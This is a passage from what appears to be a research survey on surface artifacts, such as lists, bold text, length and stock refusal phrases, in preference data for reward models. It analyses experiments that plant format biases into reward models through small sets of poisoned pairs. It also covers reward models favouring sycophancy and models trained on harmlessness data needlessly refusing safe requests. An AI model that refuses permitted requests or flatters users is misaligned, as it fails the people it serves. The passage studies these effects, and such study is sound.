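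The statistical tests correctly flagged none of the 112 quality criteria, but they flagged only six of the 68 criteria that the researchers had classed as irrelevant to quality. A language model caught the others by judging whether each criterion measured the quality of the work or the circumstances of its collection. The final classification of such criteria also rests on this kind of judgment, so the result is not an independent test of the language model. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* argues that some judgment is unavoidable. Statistics computed from the texts and labels cannot determine whether length is part of what readers reward or a by-product of sampling, because that depends on what one wants to measure.

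Movva and colleagues did not plant artifacts, so it is unclear how small a surface difference their features can detect. Adding a single character to the end of a long response might barely change its embedding.

### What shuffling the labels can rule out

Audits that require no feature list are easy to overinterpret, because a classifier with access to everything in the responses can use any difference between them. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fed chosen and rejected responses to several language models and recorded their internal activations. The two groups mostly overlapped, but their centers were distinct. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the centers coincided. They concluded that the separation reflects "genuine preference structure" and is not a product of the visualization.

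The second half of that conclusion follows, but the first half does not if "genuine" means content. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything else, including length and bullets. If a dataset's pairs differed only in surface features and the bulleted version always won, the chosen and rejected activations would probably separate, because language models represent formatting. Shuffling the labels would remove that separation, just as it would in a dataset where only correctness mattered.

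Two other results in the paper have the same limitation. Galatolo and Beloucif repeated the analysis with a model released before the dataset, and a linear classifier trained on its activations still reached 78.3% accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the labels, but it doesn't rule out a length effect. On Anthropic's data, the classifier's accuracy of around 60% was close to the 63% agreement rate between annotators. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier may capture a genuine preference, but annotators who share a preference for long answers will also agree with each other.

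A more informative version would shuffle labels only among pairs with similar surface differences, for example pairs where the first response is about 50 words longer and has three more bullets. This keeps the labels' link to length and bullets but removes their link to anything else. If the real labels still give a clearer separation than the shuffled ones, something other than length and bullets must track the label, though it could be another surface feature the auditor hasn't thought of.

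The distinction matters in practice because Galatolo and Beloucif propose training the classifier on up to 500 labelled pairs and using it to label 50,000 or more new ones for preference training. If length predicted 65% of the original labels and the classifier relied on length alone, it would mark the longer response as chosen in every new pair, so length would predict 100% of the new labels.

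## Controlled experiments: whether models learn the surface features

A surface feature can predict the labels in a dataset without influencing a model trained on that dataset. Content may be easier for the model to use, or the model may be unable to detect the feature. Researchers test for this influence by changing the format of a response without changing its words, then checking whether the model's judgment changes.

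### Editing only the format

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) gives an example from another task, classifying scientific texts as human-written or machine-written. In three of the paper's datasets, the human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while most machine-written ones were single blocks of text. Four formatting features alone separated the two groups almost perfectly.

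To see whether detectors relied on this cue, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing typical of human-written ones, and checked with code that every letter and digit stayed the same. As a placebo, they applied the format typical of machine-written abstracts. On these three datasets, the human format reversed 42–58% of one public detector's correct decisions, beyond any effect of the placebo. The 20–27% figure in the paper's abstract is the average fall in that detector's score. The average score of another detector, RADAR, barely changed on the same texts.

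They also fine-tuned two models on these datasets. RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps line breaks, had a macro-F1 of at least 0.995. DeBERTa cannot use line breaks because its tokenizer discards them, and its macro-F1 was between 0.69 and 0.77.

### Responses identical except for one format

In *From Lists to Emojis*, the source of the earlier figures for GPT-4 Turbo and ArmoRM, Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on models that judge or score responses. They used seven open models to generate responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, kept 200 responses containing a given format, and made a copy of each without that format. With 200 pairs, chance alone can move the figure for a model with no preference for the format about 7 points above or below 50%.

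| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% |

Six of the seven models strongly prefer bold text, but their preferences on emojis differ. FsfairX picks the emoji version 15% of the time, so it relies on emojis about as strongly as GPT-4 Turbo does, but in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as unbiased on emojis and exclamation marks because they count only preferences for a format as bias.

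Two of the figures for lists are doubtful. The paper's detailed results give 82% for Zephyr-Beta instead of 50%, and GPT-4 Turbo's wins plus half its ties come to 71% instead of 75.75%. If 82% is correct, Zephyr-Beta learned the preference for lists that its training data would suggest, and the 50% figure, which implies no preference, is a reporting error.

The method may overstate the preference for lists, because removing the markers from a list can leave a paragraph that reads worse than one written as prose. Bold formatting is easier to remove without making the text worse.

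### Planting a preference in a reward model

These tests show that models have format preferences but not where the preferences come from. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced a format preference into the training data themselves. They took 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses differed by more than one point in quality score, and deleted every pair that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of surface-only pairs in which the formatted version was always chosen, and trained a reward model on the mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

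| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, most of the effect appeared with the first 100 or so pairs, while the preference for bold text grew slowly and then jumped. The paper reports one figure per setting and no repeated runs, so the exact shape of these curves may not be reliable, but the overall rise is much too large to be chance.

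Zhang and colleagues also describe the 57.5% result for bold text, with no added pairs, as a significant bias that remained after the cleaning. With 200 test pairs, the 95% interval is about 51% to 64%, so this is weak evidence of any bias.

The planted signal was stronger than the "less than 1%" figure suggests. After the cleaning, only the planted pairs contained the format, and all of them favored it, so the reward model was never trained on a pair in which a plain response beat a bulleted one. In ordinary UltraFeedback data, where about 30% of responses contain lists, the 500 planted pairs would be mixed with thousands of others that also contain lists.

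Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model in the same way on the original data, without deleting the formatted pairs or planting any. It chose the bold version 89% of the time and the version with a list 92.5% of the time. Since the model trained on the cleaned data was close to indifferent, these preferences very likely came from the pairs that the cleaning removed. Yet lists predict only about 53% of UltraFeedback's labels, and bold text barely more than half. This weak link between format and label was apparently enough to produce a strong preference between responses that differed only in format.

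### From the reward model to the language model

A biased reward model matters mainly because developers use it to train language models. Zhang and colleagues first tested this kind of training with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. They did this with each of four reward models, one trained on the cleaned data and three with planted preferences. All four resulting language models used bold text and lists more often than the starting model, including the one trained using the cleaned-data reward model.

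The paper takes this last result as evidence that cleaning the reward model's data is not enough. Another possible explanation is that this language model's better answers tend to contain lists, in which case even a reward model that ignores formatting would choose more answers with lists.

In a version of the experiment that did not train the language model, the model wrote several responses and the reward model picked the best. When the reward model had learned both planted preferences, the share of final answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increases were modest, probably because the candidates also differed in content and many shared the same format.

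The next experiment compared training methods, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that had received no preference training and rarely used bold text. It used the reward model with both planted preferences. In offline DPO, responses to 60,000 prompts were generated and ranked once. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and in each, the latest version of the model wrote new responses for the reward model to rank. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, the model writes responses throughout training and is adjusted according to their scores. The last column below is a win rate judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length.

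| Model | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Earlier iterative DPO model, no planted pairs | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| Earlier PPO model, no planted pairs | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Bold text became far more common with the two methods that keep generating new responses. A likely explanation is feedback. Once the model uses bold text in more of its candidate responses, the reward model can favor it in more of the new pairs. Extra data do not explain the increase, because the first round of iterative DPO, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did on all 60,000.

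The table doesn't show how much of the increase is due to the planted pairs. Other groups trained the models in the last two rows from the same starting point, with reward models that used more preference data. One of these models uses bold text more than any of the deliberately biased models, so ordinary preference data may be enough to cause the same increase. Measuring the effect of the planted pairs would require repeating the iterative runs with the cleaned reward model.

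Iterative DPO tripled the win rate, but scores on a harder mathematics test and on a coding test changed by no more than a point. Some of the gain in win rate may come from formatting, because GPT-4 itself favors bold text and lists, and the win rate is adjusted only for length.

All of these training runs used Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024. The test with edited responses has been partially replicated on newer models.

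### Five features compared with human judgments

A preference for lists is only an error if it departs from what people want. Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose counts of lists and jargon in training data appeared earlier, compared models with people on the same edited pairs. They studied five features:

- length, meaning wordiness that adds nothing substantial
- structure, meaning list formatting
- jargon, meaning unnecessary technical terms
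- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims where a few specific ones would help more

To make a counterfactual pair, GPT-4o rewrote a response to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so marks left by rewriting should appear in both. Unlike deleting list markers, this method addresses the damage problem.

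Each feature had 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The three judges for vagueness were the researchers, because those pairs needed expert knowledge. *Skew* is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration* is how often its choice differs from the human majority.

Four reward models, built on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, so the format preference in the earlier tests is not unique to the original Llama 3. But people preferred structure about equally often, and miscalibration on this feature was only 12.6%. The models differed from people much more on length and jargon. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%.

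Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. If a model and the human majority chose independently at the rates given for jargon, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models were no better than independent guessing at identifying when people wanted technical language.

Three large language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

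Some of the measured disagreement between models and people arises because the people disagreed with each other, and no model could match such noisy labels very closely. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔. The score for length is 71.9%, so all three people agreed on only about 16% of those pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then correlated each feature with the choices. On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 with the human labels and +0.36 with a strong reward model's labels. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their signs. On average, people leaned slightly against these features, while the reward model leaned towards them. The averages also combine features that people like, such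 as structure, with others they dislike.

Whether the training data caused these preferences is less clear. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators favored structure and jargon. Length, vagueness and sycophancy, however, correlated about as strongly with the training labels as with the human labels on the counterfactual pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer versions. The training labels, on average, therefore don't explain why the models favored long or vague answers. Correlations with other features could explain it, as could preferences the underlying language models already had.

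Not all five are surface features. Swapping a specific claim for several general ones changes what a response says, and so can agreeing with the user. Even length is hard to isolate, since the longer answer in the paper's example adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it reduces cortisol. The appendix also appears to contain an error, since its instruction for removing structure is for the model to remove agreement with the user. If the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs may differ less in formatting than intended.

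### Training against the features

The same researchers tried to reduce the preferences with new training pairs. They made each counterexample by finding a pair in which neither response had a given feature and having GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response only. They then fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The figures for each feature, with 95% intervals in brackets, show a less even improvement.

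| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | Change in skew (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | −29.8 |
| Jargon | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | −25.8 |
| Length | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | −15.2 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | −7.9 |
| Structure | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | −10.0 |

Jargon and vagueness account for nearly all of the drop in miscalibration, and they are the only features whose intervals exclude zero. Miscalibration rose slightly on structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the models had already favored structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy less than people did. That explanation fits how they made the new pairs, in which the feature appears only in the losing response. Such pairs teach a model to avoid the feature. To train a model to ignore it, a developer would also need pairs in which the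 better response has the feature.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as training on each alone. Skew on length fell from 60.1% to 45.2% and skew on jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, while the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. The researchers did not use the corrected reward models to train a language model, so the effect on its responses is unknown.

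### A regression on wanted and unwanted features

Editing one feature at a time cannot show how features compare when a reward model sees them all together. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated this with a regression on Anthropic's 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each text had any of 19 features. Two were *targets*, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were *spoilers*, which a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression is

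r(t) = α_i + Σ β_τ · t(τ) + ε,

where r(t) is the reward model's score for text t, t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, and α_i is a constant for each pair that absorbs the effect of the prompt. The coefficient β_τ, which the researchers call the *feature imprint*, is the number of points the feature adds when the others stay the same.

They compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus the Anthropic data. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Scores span about 14 points in both models, so a difference in scale doesn't explain the changes. Here, preference training increased the reward for harmlessness, a target, and reduced the reward for eloquence, a spoiler, although the second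 model still rewarded eloquence.

Revel and colleagues also had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. In the cases where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that a correct ranking turned into a wrong one rose by a factor of 1.13, which would raise a 10% risk to about 11%.

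The regression can only attribute reward to features on its list. If harmless answers tend to open with a stock apology that isn't on the list, part of the reward for the apology will be counted as a reward for harmlessness. The labels also come from one language model, and some of them changed when the researchers used a different labeller. The reward models have only 435 million parameters and are built on DeBERTa. If they use the same tokenizer as the DeBERTa detector described earlier, they don't receive line breaks as input, so their results would be weak evidence about list formatting.

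### A cue in the prompt under DPO

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested whether training with DPO, rather than through a reward model, can make a language model depend on a cue. They used multiple-choice questions about common sense and marked the correct option with "(Reward: 5)" and every other option with "(Reward: 0)". The chosen response was the correct letter and the rejected response a wrong one, so every label was right. After training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of these questions, they moved the "(Reward: 5)" tag to a wrong option.

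| Training | Marked wrong option scores highest | Same option, no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.0% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The comparison was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the correct letter without a rejected alternative. The table suggests that dependence weakens as β holds the model closer to its starting point. But this is harder to interpret because the DPO models began with reasoning, and the test stopped after eight tokens, before any answer appeared. Jia and Wu instead checked which option letter the model gave the highest score as the next token. This may differ from the answer the model would have reached after reasoning.

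At β = 0.5 the check failed because option A scored highest on all 300 questions, regardless of the annotations. The 17.3% is the share of questions where the marked wrong option was A. At β = 0.1 the model also leaned towards A when there were no annotations. But when the marked option was not A, that option still scored highest on 52–58% of questions, so the lean towards A doesn't explain most of the effect at this β. The experiment shows that DPO can make option scores depend on a cue, at least for the two smaller values of β. It doesn't show how often the finished answers would follow the cue, or that a higher β protects against this dependence.

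Ordinary training statistics would not have shown the problem. In the runs with saved logs, the DPO models ranked every training pair correctly by the end of training, at all three values of β. In the main experiments with supervised fine-tuning, models answered 72–78% of questions correctly without annotations but followed a misplaced annotation 97–100% of the time.

Unlike in artifact separability, the cue in this setup is in the prompt, which both responses share, and the responses are single letters. A surface-only classifier given just the responses would have almost nothing to use, so an audit of the responses would miss the cue.

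### Planted cues, small models and single features

A planted cue usually predicts the label perfectly wherever it appears. Surface features in real preference data are much weaker predictors, and the experimental evidence is mixed on how much that matters. In another supervised experiment by Jia and Wu, on science questions, the model followed a misplaced annotation 94.6% of the time if the annotations had always been right in training, but only 5.3% of the time if they had been right half the time. This suggests that unreliable cues are fairly harmless when content explains every label. Yet the reward model trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback data developed a strong preference for lists, which predict the label only slightly better than chance.

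Moving an annotation to a wrong option sets the cue against the correct answer. The list test instead compares two responses with the same words, so even a tiny preference for lists can decide every pair. A reward model could choose the list in 92.5% of these pairs and still judge by content whenever the content differs. Counting choices can't distinguish a tiny preference from a large one, but one could do so by comparing how much the score changes when a list is added with how much it changes when a factual error is corrected.

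Testing features separately also misses how they interact. Zhang and colleagues used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs in their combined experiment because bold text tended to dominate when the numbers were equal. Removing some biases can also strengthen another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text is 77.5%, down from 95.5% in FsfairX, but its preference for lists is 84%, up from 68.5%.

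The reward models and language models trained in these experiments have between 435 million and 27 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models were tested only as judges that had already been trained, so the tests can show what they prefer but not which training data caused those preferences. A more capable model might recognize correct content more easily and rely less on format, or it might detect subtler surface features that small models miss. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same sets of pairs, where the chosen response is the one with bullets in, say, 55%, 65% or 80% of cases.

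## Cases where formatting or refusal is part of the answer's quality

Lists and refusal phrases often make an answer better, which is the main objection to treating them as artifacts. Someone assembling a bookcase is right to prefer numbered steps to a paragraph with the same instructions. A phrase such as "I can't help with that" usually means that the response refuses, and whether a response refuses is part of its content. Such features do not fit the definition of an artifact, and a surface-only classifier that predicts labels from them may be using something the developer wants the model to learn.

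A feature can be relevant to a response's quality and still predict the preferred response too strongly. Numbering makes correct instructions easier to follow, but it doesn't fix wrong ones. If nearly every chosen response has numbered steps, a model can learn to number its steps without learning to get them right.

### People do prefer lists

The human judgments that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected support the objection. People preferred lists even when the two responses had nearly the same content, and did so more consistently than the annotators of the training data, whose pairs also differed in other ways. It is therefore unlikely that people prefer lists only because better answers tend to contain them. However, the prompts were 100 one-sentence English questions, and participants said which answer they preferred without having to use either answer.

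These judgments don't show how to weigh a list against a factual error, so they can't justify a dataset in which lists are preferred just as often when the responses also differ in correctness.

The right weight may also depend on the setting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes 137,113 comparisons from Compar:IA, a French site where users vote between two models' answers. When the user had sent only one message, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in longer conversations. Between otherwise equal answers, these odds correspond to win rates of about 57% and 52%. The association between lists and winning did not differ significantly between the two settings. The estimates come from a regression on formatting alone, so they may partly reflect length. The paper also warns that users may continue a conversation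 for reasons related to the prompt or the earlier answers.

### The profanity test as a standard

In the checklist paper, Zhang and colleagues tested profanity, a feature that should matter in judging harmlessness. For each pair of responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data, they gave a model only the words that appeared on a list of 1,383 profane words. These words helped predict the label, but the full text added information. They call this a desirable outcome. If profanity had not helped, the data would have missed an important kind of harmful speech, and if it had been enough on its own, the data would have reflected a simplistic view of harm.

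This means that any relevant feature should help predict the label but should not be sufficient on its own. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, offensive words come close to failing this standard. The full tweets gave 0.649 bits of usable information, and the offensive words alone gave 0.563, or 87% of the total. The difference of 0.086 bits exceeds the usual tolerance of 0.01, so the offensive words are not sufficient. They would be sufficient under a tolerance of 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues consider a valid choice for someone who wants no single feature to predominate.

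The tolerance of 0.01 used for profanity in Anthropic's data is a weak check on dominance. But a tolerance of 0.1 would be too loose for most preference data, which contain much less usable information. In the Reddit dataset SHP, the text adds less than 0.1 to the usable information in length, so length would count as sufficient even though it supplies only about half of the total. Measuring a feature's share of the total usable information avoids this problem.

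Like profanity, length in SHP helps predict the label but is not sufficient to predict it. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat length as an artifact and profanity as a legitimate signal. They base this distinction on their judgment of what should matter, not on the test results.

### Lists that the user asked for

The prompt can help determine whether a list counts as content. *ReFormBench* (2026), a benchmark for correcting the format of responses, records whether a user's instruction requires or forbids features such as bullet lists and section headings. If the user asks for a list, it counts as content because providing it is part of complying with the request.

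An auditor could sort preference pairs the same way. The table shows two invented datasets, each with 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response has a list.

| Prompt | Pairs | List wins in dataset A | List wins in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a list | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Forbids lists | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Does neither | 750 | 390 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 575 | 575 |

A rule that always picks the list is right 57.5% of the time in both datasets. In dataset A, most of the rule's advantage over chance comes from pairs where the preferred response uses the format the user asked for. When the prompt asks for neither a list nor prose, lists win only 52% of the time. In dataset B, the labels don't depend on the user's format instructions, and lists win 60% of the pairs without such instructions. Of the two, dataset B would teach a model to use lists regardless of what the user wants.

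Even when users ask for a list, the response with a list should not always be preferred. The 20 exceptions in dataset A can teach a model that a requested list is worth little if its contents are wrong. Without these exceptions, the dataset would need pairs in which both responses have lists and only one is correct.

Pairs are hardest to interpret when the prompt implies a format without asking for it, as a request for a recipe implies a list of ingredients. An auditor could set a reasonable expectation for such prompts by asking people to compare surface-only pairs for each type of request.

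### Four refusal pairs

Refusals raise the same problem, and their surface features are also easy to confuse with their content. Suppose a phrase detector flags any response containing "I'm sorry", "I can't" or "I cannot". Three of the four invented pairs below use a harmful request, "How can I secretly read my ex's texts?", and the fourth, which contains a needless refusal, uses a harmless one, "How do I kill a frozen program?"

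| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | Install a hidden monitoring app. | Chosen (correct) |
| Needless refusal | Open the task manager and end the program. | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | Rejected (correct) |
| Reworded refusal | I can't help with that. | I won't help with that. | Chosen only (both refuse) |
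| Apology, then help | Reading her texts would violate her privacy. Consider talking to her instead. | I'm sorry you're going through this. Install a hidden monitoring app. | Rejected only (the chosen response refuses) |

The detector correctly identifies both justified and needless refusals as refusals, but whether the flagged response is preferred depends on the prompt. In a dataset with 500 pairs containing justified refusals and 500 containing needless ones, the flagged response wins half the time, so refusal looks irrelevant. With 900 justified refusals and 100 needless ones, it wins 90% of the time, so refusal looks like a strong artifact. Every label is correct in both datasets, but the score of a classifier that sees only the responses changes with the mix of prompts.

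To correct for this, an auditor can add a feature equal to the difference in refusal between the two responses, with the sign flipped when the request is harmless. This feature predicts every label in both datasets. But someone has to judge harmfulness from the meaning of the request, because a keyword search would flag "kill a frozen program" as a threat.

By the profanity standard, even this combined feature should not be enough to identify the preferred response across a whole dataset. If it were, training on the pairs would teach a model when to refuse, but not how to answer well when it complies or how to refuse without being curt. Teaching those skills requires pairs in which both responses comply or both refuse.

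The reworded refusal shows why refusing and refusal phrases need separate treatment. Both responses refuse, so this is a surface-only pair, but the detector reports a difference in behavior. If responses with "I can't" were regularly preferred to those with "I won't" in a dataset, the wording would be an artifact even though the refusal itself is content. In the last pair, the detector misclassifies both responses, flagging the one that complies and missing the one that refuses.

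### How reliable phrase detection is

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, checked a phrase-based refusal detector by hand. Three small open models wrote 360 responses to questions about people of two nationalities, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to them. The detector flagged responses containing "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", as well as very short responses. Of the 67 responses it flagged, 63 were real refusals, a precision of 94% (95% interval 85–98%).

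The phrase was a more reliable sign of refusal when it opened the response. All 54 responses that began with it were refusals, compared with only nine of the 13 where it appeared later. In the four errors, the phrase occurred in the middle of a substantive answer.

Missed refusals are harder to count. In a second set of 360 responses, the detector found 71 refusals but missed 20 more because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't" instead of a straight one. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans, and including them raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76. In preference data, the same fault could make two models appear to refuse at different rates when they differ only in punctuation. Kashif and colleagues searched the unflagged responses for other refusal phrases and found no further refusals, but they did not estimate the miss rate from a random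 sample.

A longer phrase list catches more refusals but also more ordinary answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a list that includes "as an ai", "my purpose" and "i do not have". In Kashif and colleagues' first set of responses, 36 opened with a statement that the model is not human and then answered the question. If the longer list flagged all of them, precision could fall from 94% to about 61%. Kashif and colleagues recommend recording such responses as a third category.

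A model judge can classify the whole response instead of searching for phrases. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses GPT-4o to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. A second judge from another model family agreed with GPT-4o in 95.2% of the cases it didn't refuse to judge. The researchers also checked a sample by hand and found the judgments accurate, which matters because two judges can make the same errors.

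### The 72–73% refusal rate in Anthropic's data

*Preference learning in shades of gray* reports refusal rates of around 72–73% for both chosen and rejected responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and concludes that refusal does not strongly distinguish the responses people prefer. However, the rate is implausibly high, and the paper gives no phrase list or detection method.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) found that the helpfulness portion makes up about 73% of the dataset and is largely about everyday subjects such as cooking and holidays. Even if every response in the harmlessness portion were a refusal, about 62% of the helpfulness responses would also have to be refusals for the overall rate to reach 72%. But the three language models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the helpfulness portion alone refused only about 0.1% of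 safe test prompts and at most 1.4% of unsafe ones.

Refusals are not that common in the harmlessness portion either. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of its chosen conversations and sorted them into three groups:

- In 11.8%, the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- In 44.5%, the model failed to answer, for example by producing nonsense, misunderstanding the question or asking for more information.
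- In 43.7%, the response was harmful, and annotators chose it only because the alternative was worse.

Each conversation had only one reader, but errors of judgment are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The detector likely read whole dialogues, which would explain the 72–73%. The dataset stores each pair as two full conversations that are identical up to the last reply, so a refusal phrase in an earlier turn, or a user's own "I can't", would count on both sides. This would raise both rates and shrink the difference between them. If 60% of dialogues had a match in a shared turn, a 10-point gap in the final replies would shrink to about 4 points. The average length of about 950 characters also looks more like that of a whole dialogue than of a single reply. An overly broad phrase list could also have raised the rates.

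Even accurate rates could hide opposite preferences in the two portions of the dataset. One possible sign of this is that the AUC of the paper's reward model rose from 0.74 to 0.76 when it was given a refusal indicator, which it could combine with the text of the prompt. But variation between training runs could account for a gain this small.

### Needless refusals after training

To test what models learn from these pairs, Chehbouni and colleagues trained each of the three models on the helpfulness portion alone and on the full dataset. They then counted refusals on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous.

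| Model | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness data | Safe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe prompts refused: full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.10% | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08% | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.13% | 25.95% | 62.54% |

Adding the harmlessness data made the models refuse many safe requests, though fewer than unsafe ones. In some of the counted refusals, the models had probably just failed to understand the request, because the phrase detector looked for "I'm sorry" and the models had learned to write phrases like "I'm so sorry I don't understand". The models also imitated the chosen responses before DPO, so the comparison between chosen and rejected responses may not explain the whole effect.

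GPT-2 Large's refusals also depended on words in the prompt. When safe questions differed only in the group they mentioned, it refused 92% of those with "African American" and 20% of those with "older". Chehbouni and colleagues link this to the training prompts, where some identity terms appeared more often in the harmlessness portion. A model can thus learn to refuse in response to a word, regardless of whether the request is harmful.

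In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. In one version, each refusal opened with a stock phrase and then gave a reason, while in another it gave only the reason.

Removing the phrase raised compliance with the safe XSTest prompts from 39% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49% to 75% for Mistral-7B. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, although compliance on one set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. Moving the phrase to the end of the response, with the rest nearly unchanged, raised Llama's compliance with the safe prompts to 60%. The needless refusals therefore depended partly on the phrase's position, not only on the response's content.

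This weakens the objection as it applies to refusals. Refusing a harmful request is part of a good answer, but a refusal doesn't need the stock apology, which can make a model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones. Kim and Kim used supervised training, so the result may not carry over to preference pairs. One could test this by training two models with DPO on the same pairs, with the stock phrases removed for one of them, and comparing how often each model refuses safe requests.

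## Filtering experiments: removing pairs that surface features predict

Filtering deletes pairs from a preference dataset until surface features no longer predict the label. On average, a model then can't reduce its training loss by rewarding bullets or length, only by rewarding content. In published experiments, filtering has nearly removed a format preference and halved the length of a model's answers. But it can also reverse a bias or leave too little data to train a good model.

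### How deletion overshoots

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the chosen response has better content in all of them. It has more bullet points than the rejected response in 700 pairs and fewer in the other 300. The table shows what happens as a developer deletes pairs from the 700.

| Pairs deleted | Chosen has more bullets | Chosen has fewer bullets | Share with more bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
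| 0 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| 400 | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 600 | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 700 | 0 | 300 | 0% |

Deleting 400 pairs balances the feature. Deleting 600 reverses the bias and makes it stronger than the original, since picking the response with fewer bullets is then right 75% of the time. The last row shows the result of deleting every pair that a bullet-counting classifier predicts correctly.

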